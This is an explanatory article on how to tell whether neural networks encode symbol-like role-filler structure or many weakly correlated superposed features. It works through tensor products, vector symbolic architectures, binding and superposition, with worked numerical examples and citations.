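# Symbol-like codes and many weakly correlated features in neural networks: how to tell which a model has

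## What are the two possible structures, and why does behaviour not tell them apart?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output by passing lists of numbers through successive layers of arithmetic. Engineers choose the layers and the training data, but training determines how the network stores what it learns, and people have to discover this afterwards. Since the 1980s, researchers in AI and cognitive science have disagreed about what form that storage takes. One view is that a network can develop something like the symbols of algebra or grammar, a modest number of parts that it reuses in different arrangements. The other is that it holds a very large number of statistical cues, each a poor guide on its own, and adds them up to produce its output.

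### Vectors, features and directions

A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Each layer computes new vectors from the previous ones. These are called activation vectors, and the space that contains them, with one dimension for each number in the list, is called the latent space. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) give the example of "bat" in *Understanding Large Language Models*. Its vector may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features in later layers if "baseball" came earlier in the text.

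A feature is a property of the input that the activations encode. Many features are directions in latent space. In some early word vectors, for instance, the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", so adding it to a male word gave something close to its female counterpart. If features are directions, a network can hold several at once by summing them. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two-number vectors. If "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], then "dogs jump" is [2.6, 1.5].

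The claim that networks encode features as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version is false, because some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because it allows for features that aren't directions. The survey therefore recommends that every such claim name a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset. The choice of dataset can change the result considerably. One well-known set of word vectors scored 75% on one test of king-and-queen analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

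Researchers test claims about features with two main tools. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a feature from a weighted sum of the activations. In a network trained on move lists from the board game Othello, probes for black versus white stones were only 62–75% accurate, while probes for "my stone" versus "your stone" reached 99%. An intervention is a deliberate change to the activations, made to see how the output changes. When researchers turned up a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature inside Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, the model kept writing about the bridge. A probe can show that information is present in the activations. Lee and colleagues stress that whether the network uses that information is a separate claim. Testing that claim requires an intervention.

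### Two ways to find the target of a chase

Suppose a model reads "cats chase dogs" and has to name what is being chased. It can't do this by just adding up one vector per word, as McCoy and colleagues point out, because a sum ignores order, so "dogs chase cats" would get the same vector.

A model with a symbol-like code solves this by storing which item fills each role. A role is a position in a structure, such as subject or object, and the item that occupies it is called a filler. The vector for the sentence contains, in some recoverable form, the pairs cats-subject, chase-verb and dogs-object. One recipe, the tensor product representation, multiplies each filler's vector by its role's vector and adds up the results. Later layers find the target by recovering the object role's filler. For "dogs chase cats", the model uses the same fillers and roles but pairs dogs with subject and cats with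 object.

A model with a correlational code has no slot for the object. It has many features that each say a little about the answer, and later layers combine them by weighted sums. An invented example shows how far this can go. Let positive numbers favour dogs as the target and negative numbers favour cats:

- "dogs" comes after the verb: +0.9
- "dogs" is the last word: +0.5
- "cats" is the first word: +0.4
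- dogs are the likelier chasers: −0.8

The total is +1.0, so the model correctly answers "dogs". Swapping the two nouns reverses the sign of the three word-order cues but doesn't change the world-knowledge cue. The total is then −2.6, so the model correctly answers "cats". It gets both answers right even though nothing in it stands for "object".

The model gets "cats are chased by dogs" wrong, because the nouns are in the same order as before and the total is again +1.0. Adding a cue for the word "by" would not fix this, because it would shift the total for "dogs are chased by cats" in the same direction, and the two totals need to move in opposite directions. The model needs cues for combinations of words, with −3 if "dogs" follows "by" and +3 if "cats" does. These cues correct both passives, giving totals of −2.0 and +0.4, but "it was the dogs that the cats chased" requires another cue.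 A real network can hold a great many such cues, since it can store more features than its latent space has dimensions (an arrangement known as superposition).

### Five questions in one contrast

"Symbols or correlations?" sounds like a single question. It contains at least five.

| Question | Symbol-like code | Correlational code |
|---|---|---|
| How many units are there? | Roughly a vocabulary plus a set of roles | A very large number |
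| Are their values discrete? | Yes: the object is "dogs" or it isn't | No: each cue comes in degrees |
| Can an experimenter find one unit and change it alone? | Yes, and the answer changes accordingly | Changing one cue hardly moves the total |
| Do the units recombine? | Yes: any filler can take any suitable role | Only as far as the existing cues happen to cover |
| How do the units correlate? | Fillers and roles can vary independently | Cues overlap and usually agree |

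A model can match the left-hand column on one row and the right-hand column on the next. For example, a network could have a separate on-off feature for every pairing of a word with a position, such as cats-as-subject and cats-as-object. These atomic features are discrete, and an experimenter could find one and switch it off, but they do not recombine, because cats-as-subject and cats-as-object share no parts. McCoy and colleagues doubt that language models work this way, partly because they would need an enormous number of features.

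A small number of units does not guarantee recombination either. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, imagine a language with exactly four sentences, written in logical notation as aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. The simplest way to store it is probably a list of four unanalysed items. That list is short, discrete and easy to edit, but its items have no parts to recombine.

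The question about changing one unit alone can also have a different answer from the others. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, describe a hypothetical image generator in which the neurons that change hair colour also change the foliage in the background. Someone could find the hair-colour unit in that generator and still be unable to change hair colour alone. Some correlation also comes from the world rather than the code. If dogs do most of the chasing in a model's training text, "dogs" and "subject" will tend to occur together in its activations even if it stores them as two perfectly separable parts.

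### Where the dispute began

The argument started over human minds. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* attacked connectionism, the programme of explaining thought with networks of simple units joined by weighted links. Its main evidence was the systematicity of thought and language. For example, anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". Someone who learned English from a giant phrase book could easily understand only one of them, since each page can be learned without the others. Real speakers don't have such gaps, which Fodor and Pylyshyn explained by proposing that the two thoughts, like the two sentences, have the same parts.

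To show what a network lacks, they compared two simple machines that infer A from "A and B". The first writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. This rule works for any P and Q because the longer expression contains the shorter one. The second is a network in which a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A". The "A and B" node has no parts, even though its label does, so each new inference needs a new link.

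Fodor and Pylyshyn also anticipated the reply that atomic features could represent who does what to whom. A model might represent "John loves Mary" as the set {John-subject, loves, Mary-object}. But then "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" would get the same set as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", because nothing in the set ties Mary to the loving. Finer features, such as one for being the agent of a loving of Mary, would remove the confusion, but they estimated that the model would then need about as many basic features as a language has sentences.

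They accepted that a network could run a symbol system, but said that the network would then be the hardware and the symbol system would still be the theory of thought. Their challenge to connectionists was therefore narrow. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) restates it as explaining systematicity "without merely implementing a so-called classical architecture".

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argued that a classical system, one built from reusable parts, need not be systematic either, an argument that *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) retells. Goodale and Mascarenhas describe a grammar with a rule that admits the term *a* only in first position. The grammar is made entirely of symbols, but it can form only some arrangements of its terms. They reply that such a rule is an extra complication that needs justifying, whereas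 a symbolic system without it is systematic by default. That seems fair as a point about which theory explains more, but reusable parts and systematic behaviour can still exist without each other.

### Why good answers do not reveal the structure

For a long time, the best evidence for symbols in the mind was that people combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, say sentences nobody has said before and learn rules from a handful of examples. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that neural networks now do these things comparably well, by the standards researchers apply to people. Language models can write a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes. About 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, a model from 2019, had a syntactic structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. Networks trained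 on many small learning problems, a method called meta-learning, can learn an artificial language from a few examples. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues acknowledge that odd capitalisation or a misspelling can change whether a model responds safely to a dangerous request, and that models train on trillions of words, whereas a person needs perhaps 10 to 100 million.

Their explanation borrows from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves from the procedure it uses to solve it. Networks train on data produced by grammar, logic and programming languages, which are symbolic systems. If a network approximates that data well, its behaviour will look symbolic whatever procedure it runs.

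Griffiths and colleagues conclude that such behaviour no longer supports the view that human minds compute with symbols because, they argue, networks without symbols show it too. But if those networks turn out to have built symbols during training, the link between the behaviour and symbolic structure still holds. Griffiths and colleagues name this as one way the symbolic account could recover. One of them, R. Thomas McCoy, went on to lead the 2026 work which argues that networks do contain symbolic structure. The behavioural evidence is therefore compatible with either code.

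Ordinary text is a particularly poor test because it rarely requires a model to work out roles. *Grammatical cues to subjecthood are redundant in a majority of simple clauses* (2022) reports that people who had to identify the subject of a clause from its words, without grammatical cues, were right about 89% of the time in English and 87% in Russian. A neural classifier on a similar task had a median accuracy of 87% across 30 languages. If a sentence contains "dog", "chew" and "bone", for example, the dog is almost certainly the subject. Only the remaining 10–15% of sentences, such as "Ray helped Lu", need word order or some other grammatical marker. A model with no notion of subject or object could therefore do well on a large sample of natural text.

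Harder behavioural tests help to tell the two structures apart, but only to a degree. Goodale and Mascarenhas re-examined a network that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had presented in 2023 as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. The network translates made-up words into rows of coloured discs, so "fep" might mean one disc and "fep blicket" three. Goodale and Mascarenhas kept the original grammar, generated 100 new test strings and tried each with every pairing of words and colours. The network was always right on 51 strings, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. In training it had seen rules that produce between two and eight discs, and it could not learn rules that produce a disc once or nine times.

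These failures are strong evidence against a general, reusable notion of "repeat" in that one small network. They don't prove that the network has no parts, because a system can have parts and use them badly, as people sometimes do. Goodale and Mascarenhas consider this defence and reject it in this case because they tested the version that Lake and Baroni had reported as perfectly systematic. Their deeper objection is that success would not have settled the matter either, because the four-item list handles its whole language without error.

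Two networks can respond identically to every possible input and still have very different internal structures, as a toy experiment by Kumar and colleagues shows. Their networks take in the coordinates of a pixel and put out its colour, so a single picture displays all of a network's responses. One network came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search, and the other learned by stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training networks. Both draw the same picture of a skull, so no input can tell them apart. The evolved network has close to one component for each aspect of the picture. In the other, the same concept is split into several disconnected pieces, tangled up with unrelated ones. Varying the weights reveals the difference, because the evolved network is far better at varying one underlying concept of the image. These are tiny networks that each draw one picture,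 so they provide little evidence about which structure a language model has.

Examining a model's internals does not guarantee a clear answer. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied activations because a model can answer a direct question correctly by using shallow heuristics or memorised templates. They compared sentence vectors in four language models, all small by current standards. The vector for "The lawyer saved the author" was closer to the one for "the author saved the lawyer", which reverses the meaning, than to the one for "the author was saved by the lawyer", which keeps it. People judged the sentences with the same meaning to be more similar. A second experiment used twelve sentence constructions, so that no single rule based on word order and "by" would identify who did what to whom. Classifiers found little evidence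 of these roles in any subset of the models' hidden units. Yet in BERT, the only model whose attention heads (the components that pass information between words) the team could test this way, some heads reliably tracked the roles regardless of syntax.

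## What would make part of a latent space a symbol?

Researchers have to decide what would count as a symbol before they look for one inside a network. *The Best Game in Town*, by the philosophers of mind Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, gives six marks of a "language of thought", the symbol system that they believe underlies much of thinking. Some of these marks, such as having operators for "not" and "or", concern logic, and a network could lack them and still represent who chased whom. Four narrower criteria are enough to separate a symbol-like code from a correlational one.

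| Criterion | What it requires | What would violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Finite set of values | The subject is one item from a fixed list | The filler can lie anywhere between "cats" and "dogs", and the output changes gradually along the way |
| Addressability | Given a role, an experimenter can read its filler, or overwrite it and leave the rest alone | Replacing the subject also changes the object |
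| Composability | "Cats" has the same code as subject and as object | Cats-as-subject and cats-as-object have unrelated codes |
| Independence from content | One procedure reads a role, whatever fills it | The procedure finds the subject when dogs chase cats but not when mice chase dogs |

Pictures usually lack addressability. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues point out that you can delete "square" from "pink square object" and keep "pink", but in a picture of a pink square the same patch shows both the colour and the shape. A code can have separate parts and still lack composability. If the code for "green" depends on whether it is next to "apple" or "pen", the system has no single part that means green.

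*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) turned requirements like these into tests for five image models. The pictures fell into 18 classes, each with one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of edge. In the reusability test, a classifier that had learned to recognise a horizontal layout in some classes had to recognise it in others. In the modularity test, erasing the layout from the activations had to leave the shape and the edge readable. The models passed both tests but failed a third, in which erasing a concept should have reduced the system to guessing wherever the right label depended on that concept. The erasing method may partly explain this failure, because it removed only the most prominent direction for each concept.

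People may not meet all four criteria either. Lupyan (2023), in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, argues that separate parts and role-filler independence describe human thinking poorly. The criteria pick out one kind of code, and a system could be intelligent without it.

### The binding problem

Lovering and Pavlick's pictures needed no roles, because "a horizontal row of ovals" and "ovals in a horizontal row" mean the same thing. Sentences need roles, such as chaser and chased, because a plain sum of word vectors ignores order. For example, if "cats" is the vector (1, 2) and "dogs" is (3, 1), and we leave out the verb for simplicity, then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both add up to (4, 3).

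Cognitive scientists call the task of tying each item to its place the binding problem, and it isn't specific to language. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024), a survey of proposed solutions, gives the example of a duck perched on a capybara, which has the same sum as a capybara perched on a duck. Sums also lose grouping, which Fodor and Pylyshyn complained about using the example "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally". *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2021) describes a related puzzle from the linguist Ray Jackendoff, the "problem of two", which is how a system can represent a little star and a big star as both being stars and still tell them apart.

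### Multiplying fillers by roles

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed the tensor product representation in the late 1980s. As a formula, it is:

T = Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

Here fᵢ is the vector for a filler, rᵢ is the vector for its role, and ⊗ is the tensor product. For two vectors, the tensor product is a table containing every number of the first multiplied by every number of the second. Let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role be (1, 1). Writing each table row by row, "cats chase dogs" becomes:

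- cats ⊗ subject = [[1, 0], [2, 0]]
- dogs ⊗ object = [[3, 3], [1, 1]]
- T = [[4, 3], [3, 1]]

"Dogs chase cats" gives [[4, 1], [3, 2]], so the two sentences now have different codes.

To recover a filler, a later layer multiplies T by the dual vector of the role it wants to read. A role's dual vector has a dot product of 1 with that role and 0 with every other role, so the multiplication keeps one filler and cancels the rest. The dual of subject is (1, −1), and the dual of object is (0, 1):

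- T × (1, −1) = (4 − 3, 3 − 1) = (1, 2), which is cats
- T × (0, 1) = (3, 1), which is dogs

The same two dual vectors, applied to the reversed sentence, return dogs as the subject and cats as the object. They also work on "Cats chase cats", where the same animal fills both roles. That sentence's table is [[2, 1], [4, 2]], and both dual vectors return (1, 2).

Multiplying T by the subject role itself, (1, 0), would give (4, 3), the useless sum from before. This happens because the two role vectors aren't perpendicular. If they were, and each had length one, each would be its own dual.

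An experimenter can write to a role as easily as read from it. To replace cats with mice, whose vector is (0, 3), the experimenter adds (mice − cats) ⊗ subject to T. Applying the dual vectors to the result, [[3, 3], [4, 1]], gives mice as the subject and dogs as the object. The code is therefore addressable. It is also composable, because "cats" is (1, 2) in either role, and independent of content, because the same dual vector reads the subject whatever the subject is.

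Exact unbinding requires the role vectors to be linearly independent, which means that no role is a sum of multiples of the others. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, obtain the dual vectors by inverting the matrix of roles, and this inverse exists only if the roles are independent. Two-number vectors allow at most two independent roles. If a third role, recipient, had the vector (2, 1), which is subject plus object, then "mice as recipient" would have the same code as "mice as subject and mice as object". *Mapping Natural-language Problems to Formal-language Solutions Using Structured Neural Representations* (2019) makes the general point that when roles are dependent, such a table can be split into fillers and roles in more than one way. McCoy and colleagues note, however, that with longer vectors, unbinding can remain accurate when the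 roles are slightly dependent.

A trained network is unlikely to contain a tidy table like T, so McCoy and colleagues look for a linearly transformed version, W·T + b. Here T is written out as one long list of numbers, W is a matrix that stretches, rotates or compresses it, and b is a constant shift. The transformed numbers may look meaningless individually even though the structure is still there. Heavy compression can make T hard to recover. In one case, Zhang and McCoy modelled a network's 256 activations as a compressed version of a table of 4,096 numbers. In general, the table can't be reconstructed exactly from so few activations, but an approximate inverse often worked, and they say they have no principled explanation for why.

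Quilty-Dunn and colleagues object that tensor products only simulate composition, because the original parts do not keep their identity in the result. The vector for cats appears nowhere in [[4, 3], [3, 1]], whereas the word "cats" appears whole in the written sentence. But one fixed multiplication recovers the vector exactly, as it would any other filler. Tensor products therefore meet the independence requirement if it means that later steps can use each part separately, though not if it means that the parts must be physically present. The first reading is the useful one here, because later layers can only respond to what they can extract.

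### 305 vectors or 1,500 directions

Atomic features such as cats-as-subject also solve the binding problem, but they require one direction for every combination of noun and position. Representing 300 nouns in 5 positions this way takes 1,500 directions, while a tensor product representation takes only 300 noun vectors and 5 role vectors, 305 in all.

But 305 dimensions are not enough for a readout that respects addition and detects every possible pair without error. *Tensor Products and Hyperdimensional Computing* (Qiu, 2023) proves that such a readout needs at least one dimension per pair, no matter how the code forms the pairs. For the nouns and positions above, that is at least 1,500 dimensions under either scheme.

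A network can use fewer dimensions if linear detection doesn't have to be error-free. Suppose each noun vector has 50 numbers and each role vector has 5, so that T has 250. As long as the five role vectors are independent and each role holds one noun, unbinding still returns the noun's exact vector, which can be identified by comparing it with the 300 noun vectors. The network has to store 15,025 numbers for its nouns and roles, compared with 375,000 for 1,500 unrelated directions in the same 250-dimensional space.

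The larger difference is that in a tensor product representation, anyone who knows the vectors for cats and for the object role can calculate the vector for cats-as-object without having seen it. In an atomic code, the direction for cats-as-object could be anything, even if the directions for other combinations are known.

### Other ways to bind

Tensor products grow quickly, because binding a whole sentence into a role of a longer sentence multiplies the size of the table again. *Vector Symbolic Architectures answer Jackendoff's challenges for cognitive neuroscience* gives this growth as the reason later researchers made little use of tensor products. Instead, they developed vector symbolic architectures, a family of methods, most of which keep a bound pair the same size as its parts.

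These methods typically use long random vectors as symbols. Two random vectors with 10,000 numbers each are almost certain to lie within five degrees of perpendicular, according to *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel, 2020). A designer can therefore add a symbol by drawing another random vector, and can have far more symbols than dimensions.

The best-known member of the family, Tony Plate's holographic reduced representation, binds vectors by circular convolution, which adds up each diagonal of the tensor product table, wrapping around at the edge. For "cats chase dogs", the table [[4, 3], [3, 1]] becomes (4 + 1, 3 + 3), or (5, 6). The reversed sentence becomes (6, 4). The two codes still differ, but many other tables would also give (5, 6), so no unbinding procedure can recover the original fillers in every case. Another method keeps only the main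 diagonal, which gives (4, 1) for "cats chase dogs".

With long vectors, unbinding returns the right filler plus noise from the other pairs. Kleyko and colleagues describe the usual remedy, clean-up, which replaces the noisy vector with the most similar one from a list of known symbols. *Optimal quadratic binding for relational reasoning in vector symbolic neural architectures* (2022) examines the trade-off between size and accuracy. A new binding method clearly beat holographic representations of the same size when there were few pairs. With many pairs and a code much smaller than the full tensor product, no method of the type studied did much better than a random one.

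McCoy and colleagues state that all major vector symbolic architectures are special cases of linearly transformed tensor products. This is because, as Qiu proved, binding must be a linear function of the tensor product if it respects addition. For example, binding "cats plus dogs" to a role must give the same result as binding each to the role and adding the results. Circular convolution and the diagonal method both meet this condition.

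Some complete systems are not special cases of the tensor product. Several of those that Schlegel and colleagues compare cut off or round the numbers after adding vectors, and no linear transformation can reproduce that step. Another, context-dependent thinning, combines sparse binary vectors with a logical OR and then removes some of the active bits, and it has no unbinding operation. The special-case claim holds for most of the binding operations, but it doesn't cover everything these systems do. Because those operations are all special cases of the tensor product, a good fit between a network and a tensor product can't show which of them the network uses.

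### Binding that a transformer could learn

Wattenberg and Viégas note that tensor products do not obviously match the operations in today's networks. They think a simpler scheme, matrix binding, is a closer match. It represents an ordered pair (x, y) as Ax + By, where A and B are different fixed matrices. Each matrix acts as a slot, so a later layer can distinguish the first item from the second. The attention layers of a transformer (the design behind most language models) similarly multiply information from other words by a matrix and add the result. The survey also covers schemes that link separate words by reference, such as matching tags that work like shared IDs in a database.

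Slots would complicate the search for features. If a network uses Ax + By, a concept with direction v appears as Av in one slot and as Bv in the other. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features. They imagine a layer that adds information about the previous word to each word's vector. The activations could then contain one direction for "this word is toxic" and another for "the previous word was toxic". If a researcher found only the second, it might predict toxic output quite well, yet removing it might barely change the model.

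Tensor products could produce even more duplicates, up to one for every combination. Some combinations, such as "inspiring architecture", might be too rare for feature-finding methods to detect. Wattenberg and Viégas present all this as conjecture. In 2024 they judged the evidence for vector symbolic architectures in real networks mixed. A study of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, was largely negative, while work on small recurrent networks found signs of tensor products. McCoy and colleagues have since reported good fits for much larger language models.

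Matrix binding also shows that the form of an equation is not enough to establish composability. If every noun has its own dimension, A can map each noun to any vector, and B can map it to any other. The formula Ax + By then describes an arbitrary list of atomic features as well as it describes reusable parts. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that linearly transformed tensor products have the same problem, and they address it by fitting the formula to some combinations and checking whether it predicts others.

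### Hard cases

**A continuous variable.** Suppose a network stores the size of the subject as a number that can take any value. An experimenter can read and change this number, and the network uses the same code for the size of the object. This code meets every criterion except having a finite set of values, so it has a variable in the programmer's sense, but the values aren't symbols. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues likewise count analogue magnitudes as a different format from a language of thought.

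Tensor products work equally well with discrete and continuous fillers, so a network's use of them does not show that its code is discrete. The vector (2, 1.5) is halfway between cats and dogs, and a network could bind it to the subject role and unbind it without error. Smolensky and others have developed theories of cognition that use such blends deliberately. To test whether a network treats its fillers as discrete, an experimenter could change the subject's filler gradually from cats to dogs. If the output switches suddenly from one animal to the other, the network is at least using the fillers as discrete values.

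A lookup table that assigns a random vector to each of the 90,000 ordered pairs of 300 nouns has a finite set of entries, but it is neither addressable nor composable, because changing the subject means fetching an unrelated vector. If the table instead stored the vector that the tensor product formula gives for each pair, those vectors would meet all four criteria, even though the system would still only look them up.

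Something like this may happen in practice. McCoy and colleagues discuss word2vec, an early system that stores one freely adjustable vector per word. Training can arrange the vectors so that the king-and-queen analogy holds. But if "queen" had been missing from the training text, training would not have moved its vector into place. The criteria therefore apply to the vectors a network produces, not to how it produces them.

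In a 2020 study by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, networks learned to translate English sentences into representations of their meaning. If "hedgehog" had appeared in training only as a subject, a network often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that larger networks like these might build neatly composed vectors only for combinations that appeared in training. They have not tested this explanation.

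Such a network would be composable over a limited range, so any claim about composability should specify the fillers and roles it covers. It should also specify whether the new pairs were left out of the network's training or only out of the data used to fit a description of the network. For example, a researcher can leave out "hedgehog as object" when fitting the description, even if the pair appeared many times in the network's training. If the description still predicts the right vector, the network's code for that pair has reusable parts. Testing whether the network could have handled the pair without training on it requires leaving the pair out of the network's training.

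## How can a latent space hold a great many weakly correlated features?

A tensor product representation gets by with a few hundred vectors because it reuses them. A correlational code has no such economy. Each new cue is another feature, and a network may need far more of them than its latent space has dimensions. Whether they fit depends partly on how weakly they correlate, and "weakly correlated" can mean three different things:

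- **The features rarely occur together.** Few texts mention both marine biology and abstract algebra. If each topic appears in 1% of texts and they never share one, their correlation is about −0.01, which is almost nothing.
- **Their directions barely overlap.** The dot product of the two directions is close to zero, so turning one feature up hardly affects the reading of the other.
- **Each feature predicts the answer only slightly.** A yes-or-no cue that is right 52% of the time has a correlation of 0.04 with the right answer.

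How often features occur together is a property of the data, how much their directions overlap is a property of the network, and how well each feature predicts depends on the task. A feature for "this text is in French" could have a direction almost perpendicular to every other feature's and still be very useful for predicting the next word. So finding thousands of nearly perpendicular directions in a network is not evidence that it makes decisions by adding up weak cues.

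### Superposition and interference

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case of superposition, two features in one dimension. The network stores +1 if the first feature is present and −1 if the second is. A later layer reads a positive number as the first feature and a negative number as the second. This fails only when both are present, because they cancel to 0, as if neither were present. If each feature independently appears in 5% of inputs, both appear in 0.25% of them.

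To hold a great many weakly correlated features in a latent space, a model needs a nonlinear step, such as a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A purely linear readout can account for at most half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

With more dimensions, features can have directions that are nearly perpendicular. Suppose the activation vector h is the sum of each feature's value fⱼ times its direction wⱼ, where every direction has length one. A later layer reads feature i by taking the dot product of h with wᵢ:

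wᵢ · h = fᵢ + Σ fⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ), summing over every other feature j

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. We can estimate the size of the interference using random unit vectors in 1,000 dimensions. The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, so each averages 1/1,000. A second random vector is equally likely to point in any direction relative to the first, so their dot product behaves like one of those coordinates. It averages zero and has a typical size of √(1/1,000), or about 0.03.

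Suppose the feature being read and 49 others are all active at size 1. The contributions from the other 49 have random signs and partly cancel, so the layer's reading typically differs from the correct value of 1 by about √49 × 0.032, or 0.22.

The layer also has to read the features that are absent, and noise can make some of them look present. Suppose there are 10,000 features, 50 of them are active, and the layer treats any reading above 0.5 as "present". About 1.3% of the absent features will pass by chance, which is roughly 125 false alarms against 50 real features. With only 10 active features, the noise falls to about 0.1 and there are almost no false alarms. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once.

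Choosing the directions more cleverly than at random would reduce the average overlap only slightly. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the total squared overlap. For 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, it implies a typical overlap of at least 0.030, compared with 0.032 for random directions. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found that squared overlaps shrink in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions, and that four families of open language models fit this pattern. Such models have to represent more than 50,000 tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions.

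### The toy models of 2022

Much of the current thinking about superposition goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. In one experiment, with five features and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important features when all five were always active, but it stored all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon, when they were rarely active. Networks without a ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions.

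Other runs produced opposite pairs, triangles and tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and suspected that some of it was specific to their toy model.

Most of these features were independent of one another, so interference was noise. Training spread the directions apart, and a slightly negative constant before the ReLU cut off small false readings. In tests with pairs of features that were always active together, the networks made the two directions perpendicular if there was room and put them side by side if there wasn't. When space ran out, the networks merged each pair into a single feature.

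### Reusable parts compete with packing

One member of that team, Chris Olah, later argued that superposition and reusable parts compete for the same space. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, an informal note, borrows some examples of coloured shapes from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. With four colours and four shapes, there are three obvious codes for neurons that are either on or off:

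| Code | Neurons needed | Is there a reusable "green"? |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron for each coloured shape | 16 | No |
| One neuron for each colour and each shape | 8 | Yes |
| An arbitrary on-off pattern for each coloured shape | 4 | No |

The competition arises because a set of m neurons has only 2ᵐ on-off patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2ⁿ patterns, so m neurons can hold at most m freely combinable features. If only one item occurs at a time, the same neurons can hold 2ᵐ items, though retrieving them takes a nonlinear step.

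Real features usually fall in between, since most combinations are rare and leave patterns free for other features. In another of Thorpe's codes, the colours overlap with one another and so do the shapes, but any colour can still combine with any shape. A network can therefore use both superposition and reusable parts, as long as few of the parts are active at once.

Reusable colours and shapes don't solve the binding problem, though. The eight-neuron code is the same for a red circle next to a blue square as for a red square next to a blue circle.

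### What a thousand weak cues can do

This holds whether or not the features predict an answer well. Suppose 1,000 weak features vote on a yes-or-no question. Each is right 52% of the time, their errors are independent and their votes count equally. On average 520 votes are right, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.52 × 0.48), or 15.8. Half the votes, 500, is 1.27 standard deviations below that average, so the majority is right about 90% of the time.

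Now suppose the errors of every pair of cues have a correlation of 0.01. This multiplies the variance by 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11, and raises the standard deviation to 52.4. The 500 mark is then only 0.38 standard deviations below the average, so accuracy drops to about 65%.

| Number of cues | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, error correlation of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66% | 61% |
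| 1,000 | 90% | 65% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 66% |

These figures split ties evenly and assume that the number of right votes is roughly normally distributed, which correlated votes don't guarantee. With independent errors, adding cues eventually makes the majority almost always right, but with a correlation of 0.01, accuracy never exceeds about 66%. A network could learn to give redundant cues less weight, but that wouldn't help here, because every pair is equally redundant.

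A deliberate attack is an extreme case of shared error. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, analysed a similar model in which each cue is a noisy number that is slightly biased towards the right answer. If 1,000 such cues are each right about 54% of the time, their average is right more than 99% of the time. But an attacker who shifts every cue towards the wrong answer by about a fifth of a standard deviation can make the average wrong more than 99% of the time.

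### When interference helps

Real features depend on one another, and some are more redundant than others. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) repeated the toy-model experiment with word statistics from Wikipedia. They took the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions, and cut the text into chunks of 20 lines or paragraphs. They represented each chunk as a bag of words, which is a list of 10,000 ones and zeros recording which words appeared in it. This gave them about 1.6 million training examples.

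The network compressed each list into a much shorter vector, of between 200 and 1,000 numbers in the main experiments, and tried to reconstruct it. The advantage of this set-up is that the true features are known, because they are the words. The reconstruction of word i is:

f̂ᵢ = ReLU( ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ ), summing over every other word j

Here fᵢ is 1 if the word was in the text and 0 if it wasn't, ‖wᵢ‖ is the length of the word's direction, and bᵢ is a learned constant. As before, the first term is signal and the sum is interference.

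Interference between features can help reconstruction. Suppose two words always appear together and the network has one dimension for both. It can give each a weight of 1/√2. When both appear, each word gets 0.5 from its own signal and 0.5 from the other's interference, so both reconstructions are exactly 1. When neither appears, both are 0. The two features therefore share one dimension without error, even without a ReLU. But if one word appears alone, the network reconstructs both at 0.5.

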